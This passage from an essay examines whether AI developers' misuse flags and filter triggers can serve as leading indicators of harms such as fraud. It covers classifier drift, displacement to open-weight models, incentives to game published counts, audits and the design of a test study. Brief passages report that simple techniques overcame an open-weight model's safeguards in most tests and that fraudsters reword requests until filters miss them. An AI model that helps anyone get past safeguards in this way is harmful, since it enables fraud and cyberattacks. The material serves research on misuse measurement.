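Dividing also does not correct for changes in the classifier itself. To correct for those, a company could freeze one version of the classifier and its threshold, and run it on a random sample of conversations every month. Changes to the live classifiers would then not affect this second count. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, so it would need to keep an old model available. The sample could be a small share of all traffic. If the frozen classifier flagged 0.07% of a million sampled conversations, it would produce 700 flags, with a random error of about 4%.

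*s* and *f* can change even when the classifier is frozen, because they depend on what users write. Fraudsters may learn phrases that the classifier does not recognise. If *s* drops from 90% to 60%, the number of true flags falls by a third, which an analyst could mistake for a decline in fraud. New features, such as image uploads, may produce material that the classifier cannot process. Staff could check its accuracy on fresh samples, but only for fairly common harms.

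The company could replace the frozen classifier every year or two and run the old and new versions on the same conversations for several months. Statistical offices link price indices in a similar way when they change the basket of goods. In the fraud example, the new version produces 2.7 times as many flags as the old one, so an analyst could divide the new counts by 2.7 to compare them with the old counts. This adjustment is also inexact, because the ratio changes with the number of fraudsters. If that number doubled to 2,000, the new version would produce about 2,800 flags and the old one about 1,300, a ratio of 2.2.

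A third remedy is a public, dated list of changes to thresholds, rules, coverage and units of counting. The analyst can then estimate a new slope and constant after each change. This could help with old data for which no frozen classifier exists, but it requires enough months with complete harm records between changes. Anthropic extended its classifiers' coverage in April 2026, expanded its detection systems in August and September, and introduced a new policy in November. These changes affect different signals, but if a single signal changed that often and reports took four months to arrive, an analyst would have almost no complete data between changes.

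A model like RL makes this easier because it uses changes in the indicator instead of its level. The analyst can leave out the change that spans the switch to the new threshold and use the later ones. That removes the sudden jump in flags, although the analyst still has to estimate the new slope.

The date of a policy change is also not enough to show how much of an increase in flags the change caused, because companies often change their rules in response to misuse. Anthropic says its 2026 policy draws on new patterns of misuse it observed over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. If flags rise after such an update, the company may be detecting more of the same activity, or the activity that prompted the update may still be growing. Adjusting the data as if the new policy caused the whole increase would hide any real growth in misuse.

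## When acting on the signal changes the harm

A filter trigger may record a harm that the filter has just prevented, whereas an ICU admission records a patient who is already gravely ill. A rising count of triggers can therefore mean more danger or better protection. An analyst can use a dated list of policy changes to find out when a company changed its filters, but not how the change affected the harm.

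### The same signal with opposite outcomes

In this invented example, people make 1,000 attempts a month to use a chatbot for fraud. A filter blocks every attempt it detects, and 10% of the attempts it misses cause harm. If the filter detects half of all attempts, there are 500 triggers and 50 harms. The table shows two ways the number of triggers could then rise to 800.

| | Starting month | Better filter | More attempts |
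|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Share detected | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Triggers | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Undetected attempts | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Harms | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Harms per trigger | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

An analyst who applies the starting month's ratio of one harm per ten triggers will estimate 80 harms in both cases. That estimate is correct if attempts have increased. If the filter has improved, it is four times too high, and the analyst will report a 60% rise in harm when harm has fallen by 60%.

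If *A* is the number of attempts, *s* the share detected and *h* the share of undetected attempts that cause harm, then:

triggers = *A* · *s*

harms = *A* · (1 − *s*) · *h*

harms per trigger = *h* · (1 − *s*) / *s*

If the company only counted the attempts and let them proceed, raising *s* from 50% to 80% would reduce the ratio by a factor of 1.6, because triggers would rise while harm stayed the same. Blocking the attempts also reduces harm, so the ratio falls by a factor of four. Blocking distorts the ratio more when the filter is already good. When detection rises from 98% to 99%, triggers increase by about 1% and harm halves.

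Repeated attempts can raise the number of filter triggers without any change in harm. Suppose 1,000 people each reword their request until one version gets through. If the filter's detection rate rises from 50% to 80%, the average number of times each person triggers it before succeeding rises from one to four. Total triggers rise from 1,000 to 4,000, but the same 1,000 people succeed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes persistent groups that continuously test the company's safeguards, so some real triggers probably come from repeated attempts. Counting accounts instead of requests would reduce the problem, unless each person opens several accounts.

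### Which measurement would tell them apart

The number of triggers depends on two unknowns, *A* and *s*, so the company has to measure one of them separately. It could have testers send 200 fraudulent requests and count how many the filter blocks. The filter would block about 100 at 50% detection and about 160 at 80%, a difference far too large to be chance. Dividing the 800 triggers by the measured share gives 1,600 attempts in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The weakness of this method is that testers' requests may be easier or harder to detect than real fraudsters' requests.

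Developers can also run a frozen copy of the old filter silently on every request, including those the live filter blocks. If the old filter still detects half of all attempts, it will flag 500 attempts when only the live filter has improved and 800 when attempts have increased.

Sampling the conversations that the filter let through comes closer to measuring the harm. If the filter lets through a million conversations a month and a slower, more thorough check covers 100,000 of them, the check should find about 20 attempts in the first case and 80 in the second. Unlike the number of triggers, this number rises and falls with the harm in both cases, so it would be a better leading indicator. But the check has to recognise what the filter missed, and for rare harms the sample would have to be impractically large.

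None of these measurements shows a change in *h*. A stricter filter may stop mainly careless fraudsters and leave the skilled ones, whose attempts succeed more often. If 25% of the remaining 200 attempts cause harm instead of 10%, they cause 50 harms, as many as before the filter improved. The analyst would learn this only from the recorded harms, months later.

### Why intensive-care admissions were still usable

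ICU admissions can predict deaths even though intensive care prevents some of them, because the conversion ratio already includes any constant effect of treatment. Likewise, in the example, harms stay exactly proportional to triggers as long as detection stays at 50%.

Acting on a signal makes predictions less accurate only when the effect of acting changes, and that effect is likely to change more for a filter than for intensive care. Suppose better treatment cut the death rate among ICU patients from 40% to 30%. If all deaths occurred in intensive care, deaths per admission would fall by a quarter. The fall would have been smaller in Sweden, because many people died outside intensive care. The better filter in the example cut harms per trigger by three quarters, and a company can install a new filter in an afternoon.

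Governments also responded to ICU admissions, by restricting public life when hospitals filled up. But restrictions only prevent new infections, and most people who would die in the next two weeks were already infected, so the response came too late to change the relation between ICU admissions and deaths 14 days later. A filter, by contrast, acts within seconds on the same attempt it counts.

The relationship between intensive-care admissions and deaths could still stop holding, as it apparently did after vaccination began. It could also have stopped holding if intensive-care units had run out of beds, because admissions would then have levelled off while deaths kept rising.

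### Where blocked users go

So far, the example has assumed that a person whose attempt is blocked does not try again. But the person may open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or switch to another company. They may also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own computer, in which case no developer receives the requests.

OpenAI writes that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform", and it is not always limited to one AI model. A refusal may delay a user only briefly. In the campaign against Japan's prime minister, ChatGPT refused to help in mid-October 2025, and only about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report. Other reports from this user mentioned locally run Chinese models, but it is unclear whether the user used any of them for this plan. The campaign attracted very little attention, and the YouTube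 videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, so an attempt that continues elsewhere does not necessarily cause much harm.

Some people also choose a monitored service when they could avoid one. The two groups in OpenAI's June report probably worked from China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, and used VPNs to reach it. OpenAI could not determine why they did this when Chinese open-weight models were available.

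To see how displacement affects the signal, suppose some blocked attempts continue on a service without filters, where 10% of them again cause harm. The total number of attempts stays at 1,000.

| Blocked attempts that continue elsewhere | Harms at 50% detection | Harms at 80% detection | Harms per trigger at 50% | Harms per trigger at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
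| Half | 75 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Displacement makes the better filter less useful but the conversion ratio more stable. If every blocked attempt continues elsewhere, the ratio falls by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, because each trigger still represents an attempt that may cause harm. The company could then use its triggers to help estimate total fraud, though not the fraud committed with its own model.

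This works only while people try the monitored service first. Suppose instead that 1,000 people each make one attempt a month, and anyone the filter blocks switches to an unfiltered model the next month. If the filter detects 50% of attempts, monthly triggers fall by 75% over two months, from 500 to 250 to 125, while monthly harms rise by 75%, from 50 to 75 to about 88.

### How good the alternatives are

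How many people can leave without losing much depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

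The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but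 safeguards also did little to hinder AISI's tests of earlier open models.

A lag of a few months in open-weight models probably makes no difference to someone who wants fraudulent emails, since older models already write well enough, but it offers temporary protection against advanced cyberattacks. When a sufficiently capable open-weight model appears, more of the people a company blocks can continue elsewhere, and the number of harms per trigger may rise even though nothing has changed at the company. Release dates are public, so an analyst can mark them as possible structural breaks, but the dates do not show how many users left.

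### What happened after bans on other services

No published study appears to have followed people after an AI company banned them. The closest evidence comes from social media and online crime.

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline on 11 January 2021 when Amazon stopped hosting it, and returned on 25 February. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used data from people who had agreed to let a research company track their internet use (*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, 2023). They compared the change in activity among Parler users with the change among similar people who used other fringe sites, so that events affecting both groups would cancel out.

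| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |

After Parler was shut down, its users' overall activity on fringe sites did not change significantly, but anyone who looked only at Parler would have concluded that the shutdown had worked. However, a visit to a fringe site is not in itself a harm, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that banning individual users may have different effects from closing a whole site.

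*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues) studied individual bans by matching suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with accounts on Gab, a network with looser rules. Users posted more often after moving, but the former Twitter users averaged only 167 followers on Gab, compared with 7,764 on Twitter. The sample includes only people who used Gab, so it cannot show what share of banned users moved there.

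A fraudster who changes chatbots has no followers to lose, so AI misuse may move between services more easily than a social media audience does. It is also harder to trace, because chatbot accounts have no public usernames to match. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) reports that after Reddit banned several communities, many members kept their usernames when they moved to a similar site called Voat, so researchers could follow them. Researchers could instead look for users talking about leaving, but *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cautions that such talk cannot establish whether individuals actually moved.

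The most relevant study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), measured both activity and harm after police acted against websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. In December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 such services, about half of those operating. Twenty-five returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40% and returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. More seizures in May 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks.

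An analyst who used visits to these websites to predict attacks would therefore have greatly overestimated the fall in attacks. If visits fell by 80% and attacks by 30%, attacks per visit rose to 3.5 times the earlier level. Some customers probably moved to services the police had not targeted.

Even the temporary fall in attacks may not be entirely due to the seizures. In one dataset, Vu and colleagues estimate a 39% reduction in a common type of attack after the first wave. But the same model gives a 37% reduction around the previous Christmas, when there was no comparable police action.

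### Two warnings from economics

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, argued that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities put pressure on it in order to control something. He was writing about the relation between the money supply and other economic quantities, which had become unreliable when officials tried to use it to steer the economy. Goodhart's law is often shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The original version fits a nowcast more closely because a nowcast also relies on a relation between two quantities, in this case triggers and harms.

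Robert Lucas made a different argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The coefficients in an economic model reflect decisions that people make with the current policy in mind. If the policy changes, people adapt and the coefficients change too, so analysts cannot use coefficients from the old policy to predict the effects of a new one. This applies even if nobody tries to manipulate a statistic.

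In the fraud example, raising detection from 50% to 80% would reduce harms from 50 to 20 if *A* and *h* stayed the same. But fraudsters who expect the filter to stop them may take more care or go elsewhere, which would change both. The Lucas critique therefore implies that an analyst should not use the same equation to estimate what a stricter filter would achieve. Nowcasting under a stable policy is still possible, because past data already reflect how people respond to that policy.

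### If the public read triggers as a forecast of harm

If newspapers began to report an AI company's monthly triggers as a forecast of fraud, regulators and investors would ask why the number was rising, and the company would have a reason to reduce it. The easiest way to do that would be to detect less abuse. In the example, lowering detection from 50% to 30% would reduce triggers from 500 to 300 and increase harms from 50 to 70. An analyst who still assumed one harm per ten triggers would estimate 30 harms.

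A company could also lower the number without affecting anyone's safety. It could count accounts instead of requests, or train the model to decline requests that the filter now blocks, since the model's own refusals don't count as filter triggers. An outsider could not easily tell these changes from a real decline in misuse.

Companies could also face pressure to flag more messages, including harmless ones, if readers took a high count as evidence of diligence. Amazon's over-inclusive reports of child abuse material show how far a cautious threshold can inflate a count, although there is no evidence that Amazon wanted to look diligent.

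Nobody yet uses AI companies' triggers as a forecast, so we can only infer how the companies would respond if someone did. Other fields offer better evidence. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that hospitals then operated on healthier patients, and that outcomes for sicker patients became worse. Statisticians had tried to adjust the published death rates for how ill patients were, but doctors knew more about their patients. AI companies similarly know more about their figures than anyone who reads them.

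Police in England and Wales influenced their own numbers more directly, because they decided which complaints to record as crimes. In 2014, a parliamentary committee warned that numerical targets encouraged them to record fewer crimes. Inspectors then compared complaints with the official records and estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. Poor training and supervision also contributed to the gap.

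Publication can also change the behaviour of the people a company wants to detect. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts that gave a false location became less active when the social network X made location information public. A monthly total of triggers doesn't expose individual accounts the way X's location labels did, so publishing one is more likely to change the AI company's behaviour than its users'.

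### What an independent audit could prevent

An audit could remove much of the reward for detecting less. Suppose an outside auditor sends test requests every month and publishes the share that the filter blocks. If the company lowers detection to 30%, its 300 triggers now imply 1,000 attempts, 700 of them undetected, and the estimate becomes 70 harms, which makes the company look worse.

The auditor would also need access to the company's logs to check that the company still counts the same thing and has not moved some traffic outside the filter. After repeated inspections, the police recorded more than 90% of reported crimes, which suggests that such checks can work. But better recording also raised the official number of crimes, so an audit can itself cause a structural break.

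Companies may also learn to recognise the tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. An AI company could unintentionally tune its filter to an auditor's familiar requests by using last year's tests to improve it. Auditors would need to write new requests, keep them secret, and send them from ordinary-looking accounts.

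Even an honest company with an excellent auditor can only account for what happens on its own service. An auditor shared by several companies could estimate how much misuse moves between them if it could recognise the same people on each service. It could not follow anyone who switched to an open-weight model on a private computer.

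## How the claim could be tested, and by whom

An audit can show whether a company counts its filter triggers honestly. To learn whether those counts help estimate harm, someone has to compare them with harm recorded later. In a related proposal, Abraham and colleagues have called for researchers to check classifications of AI incidents against privileged records, such as companies' internal incident tracking, insurance settlements or audit results. A test of the analogy with COVID-19 would need weekly data from at least one developer and dated records of one kind of harm. The researchers would also have to write down how they will analyze the data before seeing any results.

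### Choosing the harm

The harm chosen for the test should be common, be recorded quickly, and involve the developer's systems often enough for the developer's flags to help predict it. The table compares five candidates. Several entries are rough judgements, because nobody has published what share of any of these harms involves a particular developer.

| Harm | Recorded cases | Time from AI use to record | Share that passes through one developer |
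|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | More than a million complaints of online crime to the FBI in 2025 | Days to months | Unknown, probably small |
| Child sexual abuse material | 21.3 million reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC in 2025 | Often short | All of the reports the developer files itself, few of the rest |
| Self-harm | Many cases, but few with a known link to a chatbot | Months or longer for the link to emerge | Unknown |
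| Cyber intrusions | Incomplete, because victims often keep them secret | Often months | Unknown |
| Mass violence | Very few attacks with a known link to a chatbot | About eight months in the Tumbler Ridge case, counted from the ban | Unknown, and too few cases to estimate |

NCMEC has by far the largest count, but a developer's flags would mostly predict the developer's own reports. Fraud complaints come from victims, so they are an independent record.

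Because few victims can tell whether a scammer used AI, the analyst should count all complaints about one type of fraud, not just those that mention AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the 2025 report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the first with a section on AI. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) mentioned AI. In investment fraud, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses. These figures would rise if victims became better at recognising AI, even with no increase in fraud.

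Cryptocurrency investment fraud would be a difficult test case, despite its 61,559 complaints in 2025 (nearly 1,200 a week), because the interval between a flag and a complaint would vary widely. These scammers build trust over weeks or months before they steal anything. Of the 3,780 victims of such schemes whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% did not yet know they were being defrauded.

In business email compromise, a scammer poses as an executive or supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money. One convincing email may be enough, so the interval is probably shorter. Businesses reported $3.0 billion in losses from it in 2025. Assuming an average loss of $150,000, that would be about 20,000 complaints a year, or 390 a week.

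When harms are reported quickly, the signal adds little to the partial count. Researchers could simulate longer delays by hiding the most recent 4, 8 or 16 weeks of complaints from the models and repeating the test. That would show how the signal's value grows with the reporting delay, although a harm that is reported more slowly could still behave differently from fraud.

### What the developer and the FBI would record

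Every week, the developer would count the accounts it flagged for impersonation or phishing, the flags its staff reviewed, the violations they confirmed and the accounts they banned for fraud. It would count each account once, so that one persistent user could not produce a surge. It would also run a frozen classifier alongside the live one, for the reasons given earlier. To measure exposure, it would count conversations about business correspondence as well as total users.

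The developer would also keep a dated log of every change that could affect these numbers, including new thresholds, rules, review staff and product features. The researchers need this log from the start, because staff who wrote it afterwards might remember mainly the changes that explain an awkward result.

Random audits of unflagged conversations would show how much fraud the classifiers miss. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations were an attempt at fraud, a slower, more thorough model that examined a million of them each month would find about 100 attempts, with a random error of 10%, assuming it recognised them all. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would find about 10, with an error of 32%. The audits could therefore detect a large change in the classifiers' sensitivity within a month or two, but not a small one.

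The FBI would group complaints by the week in which the victim paid, save a copy of the table every Monday and never overwrite an old copy. These copies form the reporting triangle, and they keep a model from gaining an unfair advantage from corrections that nobody had at the time.

Such corrections can be large. Amazon filed 1,120,171 child-safety reports in 2025, then retracted 1,093,671 of them as false positives after human review, leaving 26,500. Two analysts who downloaded the same series, one before a correction like this and one after, could reach opposite conclusions about the same signal. The researchers should therefore also decide in advance which version of the series counts as the outcome, such as the total as it stands 26 weeks after each week of payments.

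### Comparing the models

The baseline model would use only the partial counts, past delays and the time of year, much like model R in Sweden. The second model would add the recent change in confirmed fraud flags, as model RL did with ICU admissions. Each week, both would estimate how many complaints would eventually be made about payments from the latest eight weeks.

The researchers would use the first year of data to fit both models and choose the lag between flags and payments. They would then test the models on the following two years without changing the lag. Otherwise, they could try all 13 lags from 0 to 12 weeks and report the best result. If the 13 results were independent, a useless signal would have a 49% chance of passing at least one test at the 5% level. Neighbouring lags give similar results, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

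The main measure would be the CRPS. Suppose the baseline's average score is 30 complaints and the signal reduces it to 28.5, an improvement of 5%, similar to the Swedish one. If the difference between the two models' scores varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 6, detecting the improvement reliably would take about 125 weeks. An improvement of 10% would take about 31 weeks. Errors in successive weeks tend to be similar, which would lengthen both periods.

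The researchers would also check how often the outcome falls outside the nowcast's 95% intervals. With a correct model, this should happen in about five of the 104 test weeks, and anything from one to nine would be consistent with chance. A signal that improved the average score but left the outcome outside the interval in 20 weeks would be dangerous, because users would trust the nowcast too much.

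A third model would replace the fraud flags with flags from an unrelated category, such as sexual content, which should not predict false invoices. If these flags improved the nowcast as much as the fraud flags did, both improvements would probably come from something the categories share, such as growth in users. This comparison guards against the error in the flu study, where basketball searches matched flu cases because both followed the season.

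A faster version of the study could use existing data. The FBI records the date it receives each complaint, so it could reconstruct what it knew in any past week, apart from later corrections. A developer could supply its old flag counts if it has kept them. The study might take months instead of years, but the researchers would have to account for past classifier changes that the developer may not have logged. They would also need to commit to their analysis before anyone joined the two datasets.

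### How many cases the test needs

To test whether recorded harm responds to the signal, researchers have to be able to see a change in recorded harm at all. Suppose incidents average 2 a month and the average then rises to 2.5. If the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the number of months needed in each period is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₂ − *λ*₁)²

Here *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the two averages. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × 4.5 / 0.25, or about 141 months. Researchers would need almost 12 years of data before the rise and another 12 after it. (For the earlier example of attacks that rise from 2 to 2.4 a month, nine years on each side give only about an even chance of detection. At 80% power it takes 18.)

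For the same rise of 25%, the time needed falls in proportion to the number of cases.

| Recorded cases a month | Example | Months needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Self-driving incidents in the AIID | 471 |
| 2 | The calculation above | 141 |
| 13 | Deepfake incidents in the AIID in 2025 | 22 |
| 100 | | 3 |
| 1,700 | Business email compromise, at the assumed average loss | Less than 1 |

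These are minimums, because real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the variance is three times the mean, the test takes three times as long. Abraham and colleagues found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their AI incident data. A ratio of 12 would turn the 22 months for deepfakes into about 22 years. That is too pessimistic, because much of the variance comes from deepfake incidents growing from almost none to 13 a month, and a model can allow for growth. The ratio for self-driving cars probably describes the number of news reports. It cannot describe monthly incidents, because there were never more than four.

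Large counts are not enough, however, because a developer's flags can only track fraud that involves its own model. If that fraud accounts for 10% of all complaints and grows by a quarter, the increase adds only 2.5% to the total.

Suppose the weekly total normally varies by 10%, partly by chance and partly because of holidays and large scam campaigns. If *c* is this variation and *r* is the relative rise in the total, each period must last roughly 15.7 · *c*² / *r*² weeks.

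| Developer's share of the fraud | Rise in total complaints | Weeks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 10 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 251 |
| 1% | 0.25% | About 25,000 |

Halving the share quadruples the time needed. At 10%, even a harm with hundreds of cases a week takes nearly five years on each side. Larger swings in misuse would shorten this, since a doubling of misuse at a 10% share would show after about 16 weeks. Pooling data from several developers would also help, if misuse rises at all of them together.

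Researchers should therefore estimate the share before they begin. Where a complaint includes the fraudulent email, each developer could search its recent outputs for the same text. Scammers edit what they copy and developers delete old conversations, so the search would miss some matches. But if it found almost none in several thousand complaints, a full study with that developer would probably be a waste of time.

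### Why published figures are not enough

Outsiders cannot run this test with the figures companies publish. Anthropic's series of banned accounts has only four points, one for each half-year since July 2024. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so a weaker relation would usually go undetected.

The figures also come too late. Anthropic published its total for January to June 2026 on 23 July, when the bans it covered were between about three weeks and almost seven months old. By then, a public database might already have listed many of the harms the bans could have helped predict. The company itself could have the same counts within a day.

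Records of harm are slow to become public too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that the FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, but the FBI did not publish its 2025 totals until 6 April 2026. Outsiders therefore wait three to 15 months for data the FBI already holds. If the FBI agreed to release weekly counts, it would remove most of that delay without victims having to report anything new.

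Legally required reports give more detail than voluntary ones. OpenAI's 2025 report under the EU's Digital Services Act breaks down the company's actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction imposed. A nowcast of fraud needs this kind of breakdown. But the figures are annual and cover only the EU, and OpenAI warns that changes in products, policies or methods may affect comparisons between periods.

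The report also gives median times to act, which could show how early a signal is available. For broad categories, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategory medians without weighting them by volume. A subcategory with three cases counts as much as one with three million, so the result may not reflect the time to act in a typical case.

Anthropic's first report under the Act appeared in February 2026. It covers May to December 2025 and includes only some features of Claude.ai. To combine it with OpenAI's report, an analyst would need to know how much the two reports overlap in the services and periods they cover.

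A California law, SB 243, will soon require a count that comes closer to a developer-side signal. The law covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like social conversations. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer the user to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). From 1 July 2027, each operator must report how many of these referrals it made in the previous calendar year (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, section 22603). The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must then post data from the reports on its website (Health Law Advisor).

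A yearly total cannot serve as a leading indicator, because a referral from January 2026 would first appear in a report 18 months later. The number also depends on each operator's protocol. A chatbot that offers a hotline after any mention of sadness will issue more referrals than one that waits for an explicit plan. But operators will have to build a system to count referrals anyway, so requiring them to report the count every week, along with user numbers and any change in protocol, would add little work.

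### Who can obtain the data

Regulators can require companies to hand over internal data, which researchers cannot do. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information for a market study, including how they monitor and enforce compliance with their own rules. The FTC usually publishes a report after such a study, but the process can take years (Claims Journal, 2025). That could be soon enough to show how flags related to harm in the past, but a working nowcast needs data every week.

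The FTC opened a separate investigation into possible consumer protection violations in summer 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 14 October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies have received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI has also received a subpoena in a multistate inquiry into possible harm to users (Fortune, 2026).

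These investigations could reveal how the companies count flags and what they knew about particular incidents. But they are a poor basis for a nowcast. Investigators collect evidence for a possible lawsuit, so they look for failures rather than a consistent weekly series, and much of what they receive may stay confidential.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from the largest services to study systemic risks in the EU. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. A service's duties under the Act normally begin four months after the European Commission designates it, which for ChatGPT means around the end of 2026. Researchers who used Article 40 would have to study European fraud reports instead of the FBI's.

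In the United States, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports of AI incidents under common standards. It also recommends exploring the automatic collection of technical data. If the standards included weekly counts of flags and users, the same system could supply both the abuse signals and the harm reports needed for the comparison. However, the proposal is mainly meant for learning from incidents, and a record of incidents alone would omit flags that were not followed by harm.

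### Privacy

Flagged conversations can contain confessions, medical details and the names of other people. The proposed study would not require any of this, because its models can use weekly totals alone. Under SB 243, operators likewise report the number of referrals but no personal information about users, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes.

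A company can protect the totals further by adding random noise. Suppose it counts each account at most once a week and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, drawn from a suitable distribution. Adding or removing any one account then changes the probability of any published total by no more than about 10%, so an outsider learns almost nothing about that account from one week's number. The protection weakens if the same account appears in many weekly totals. The noise changes a total of 10,000 flags by about 0.1%, but in a category with only 20 flags it would hide most real changes.

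Counting conversations by subject is harder, because it requires reading them. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool it built to do this. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that involve too few users, and analysts see the descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups instead of the conversations.

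Clio could measure exposure for the fraud study by estimating how many conversations concern invoices or payments. Anthropic would need to keep the categories and the version of Claude fixed, or the groups could change from week to week. Clio is much less suitable for studying planned attacks, because the rule that protects individuals by discarding small groups would also remove the rare activity the analyst wants to count.

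The random audits raise the most serious objection, because they examine people whom nothing has flagged. An automatic check could screen the conversations first, so that staff read only the few it marks, but some innocent users would still have a stranger read what they wrote. A developer could limit audits to users who have agreed to them, but fraudsters would presumably decline, and the audit would miss the people it is meant to find. For fraud, which is common and costly, a small audit seems defensible if users know about it.

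### Rivals, fraudsters and lawsuits

Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. Competitors could use the counts to estimate how many customers a company has, and investors could mistake better detection for worse abuse. Detailed data on thresholds might help fraudsters avoid them.

Most of this information can stay secret without spoiling the test. The company could multiply all its flag counts by a secret constant, and the model's coefficient would adjust to the new scale. Outsiders would still see how fast the counts grew. To hide that as well, the researchers could run their code on the company's computers and publish only the scores of the models with and without the signal. An independent auditor would need to check that the input data were genuine.

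Legal risk is harder to remove. A study might show that a company did nothing about a rise in fraud flags that it saw months before complaints increased, and victims' lawyers would want that evidence. Curi reports that Anthropic has told investors the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. A company in that position has little reason to volunteer for a study that may produce more evidence against it.

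Wei and Heim found the same conflict in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Reporting systems can be used to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, but few are used for both, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report voluntarily. They suggest that pursuing both goals could require separate systems. Aviation has several voluntary programmes for workers such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians.

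A body that cannot impose fines would therefore be the best host for the study. It could receive the developer's counts and the FBI's complaints, run the agreed analysis and publish the result, even if it is negative. Lawmakers could bar the use of the study's data in lawsuits while leaving the developer's original records open to courts and regulators. Victims could then still obtain any evidence that would have been available without the study. Without such a law, a subpoena might force disclosure despite any promise of confidentiality between the developer and the researchers.
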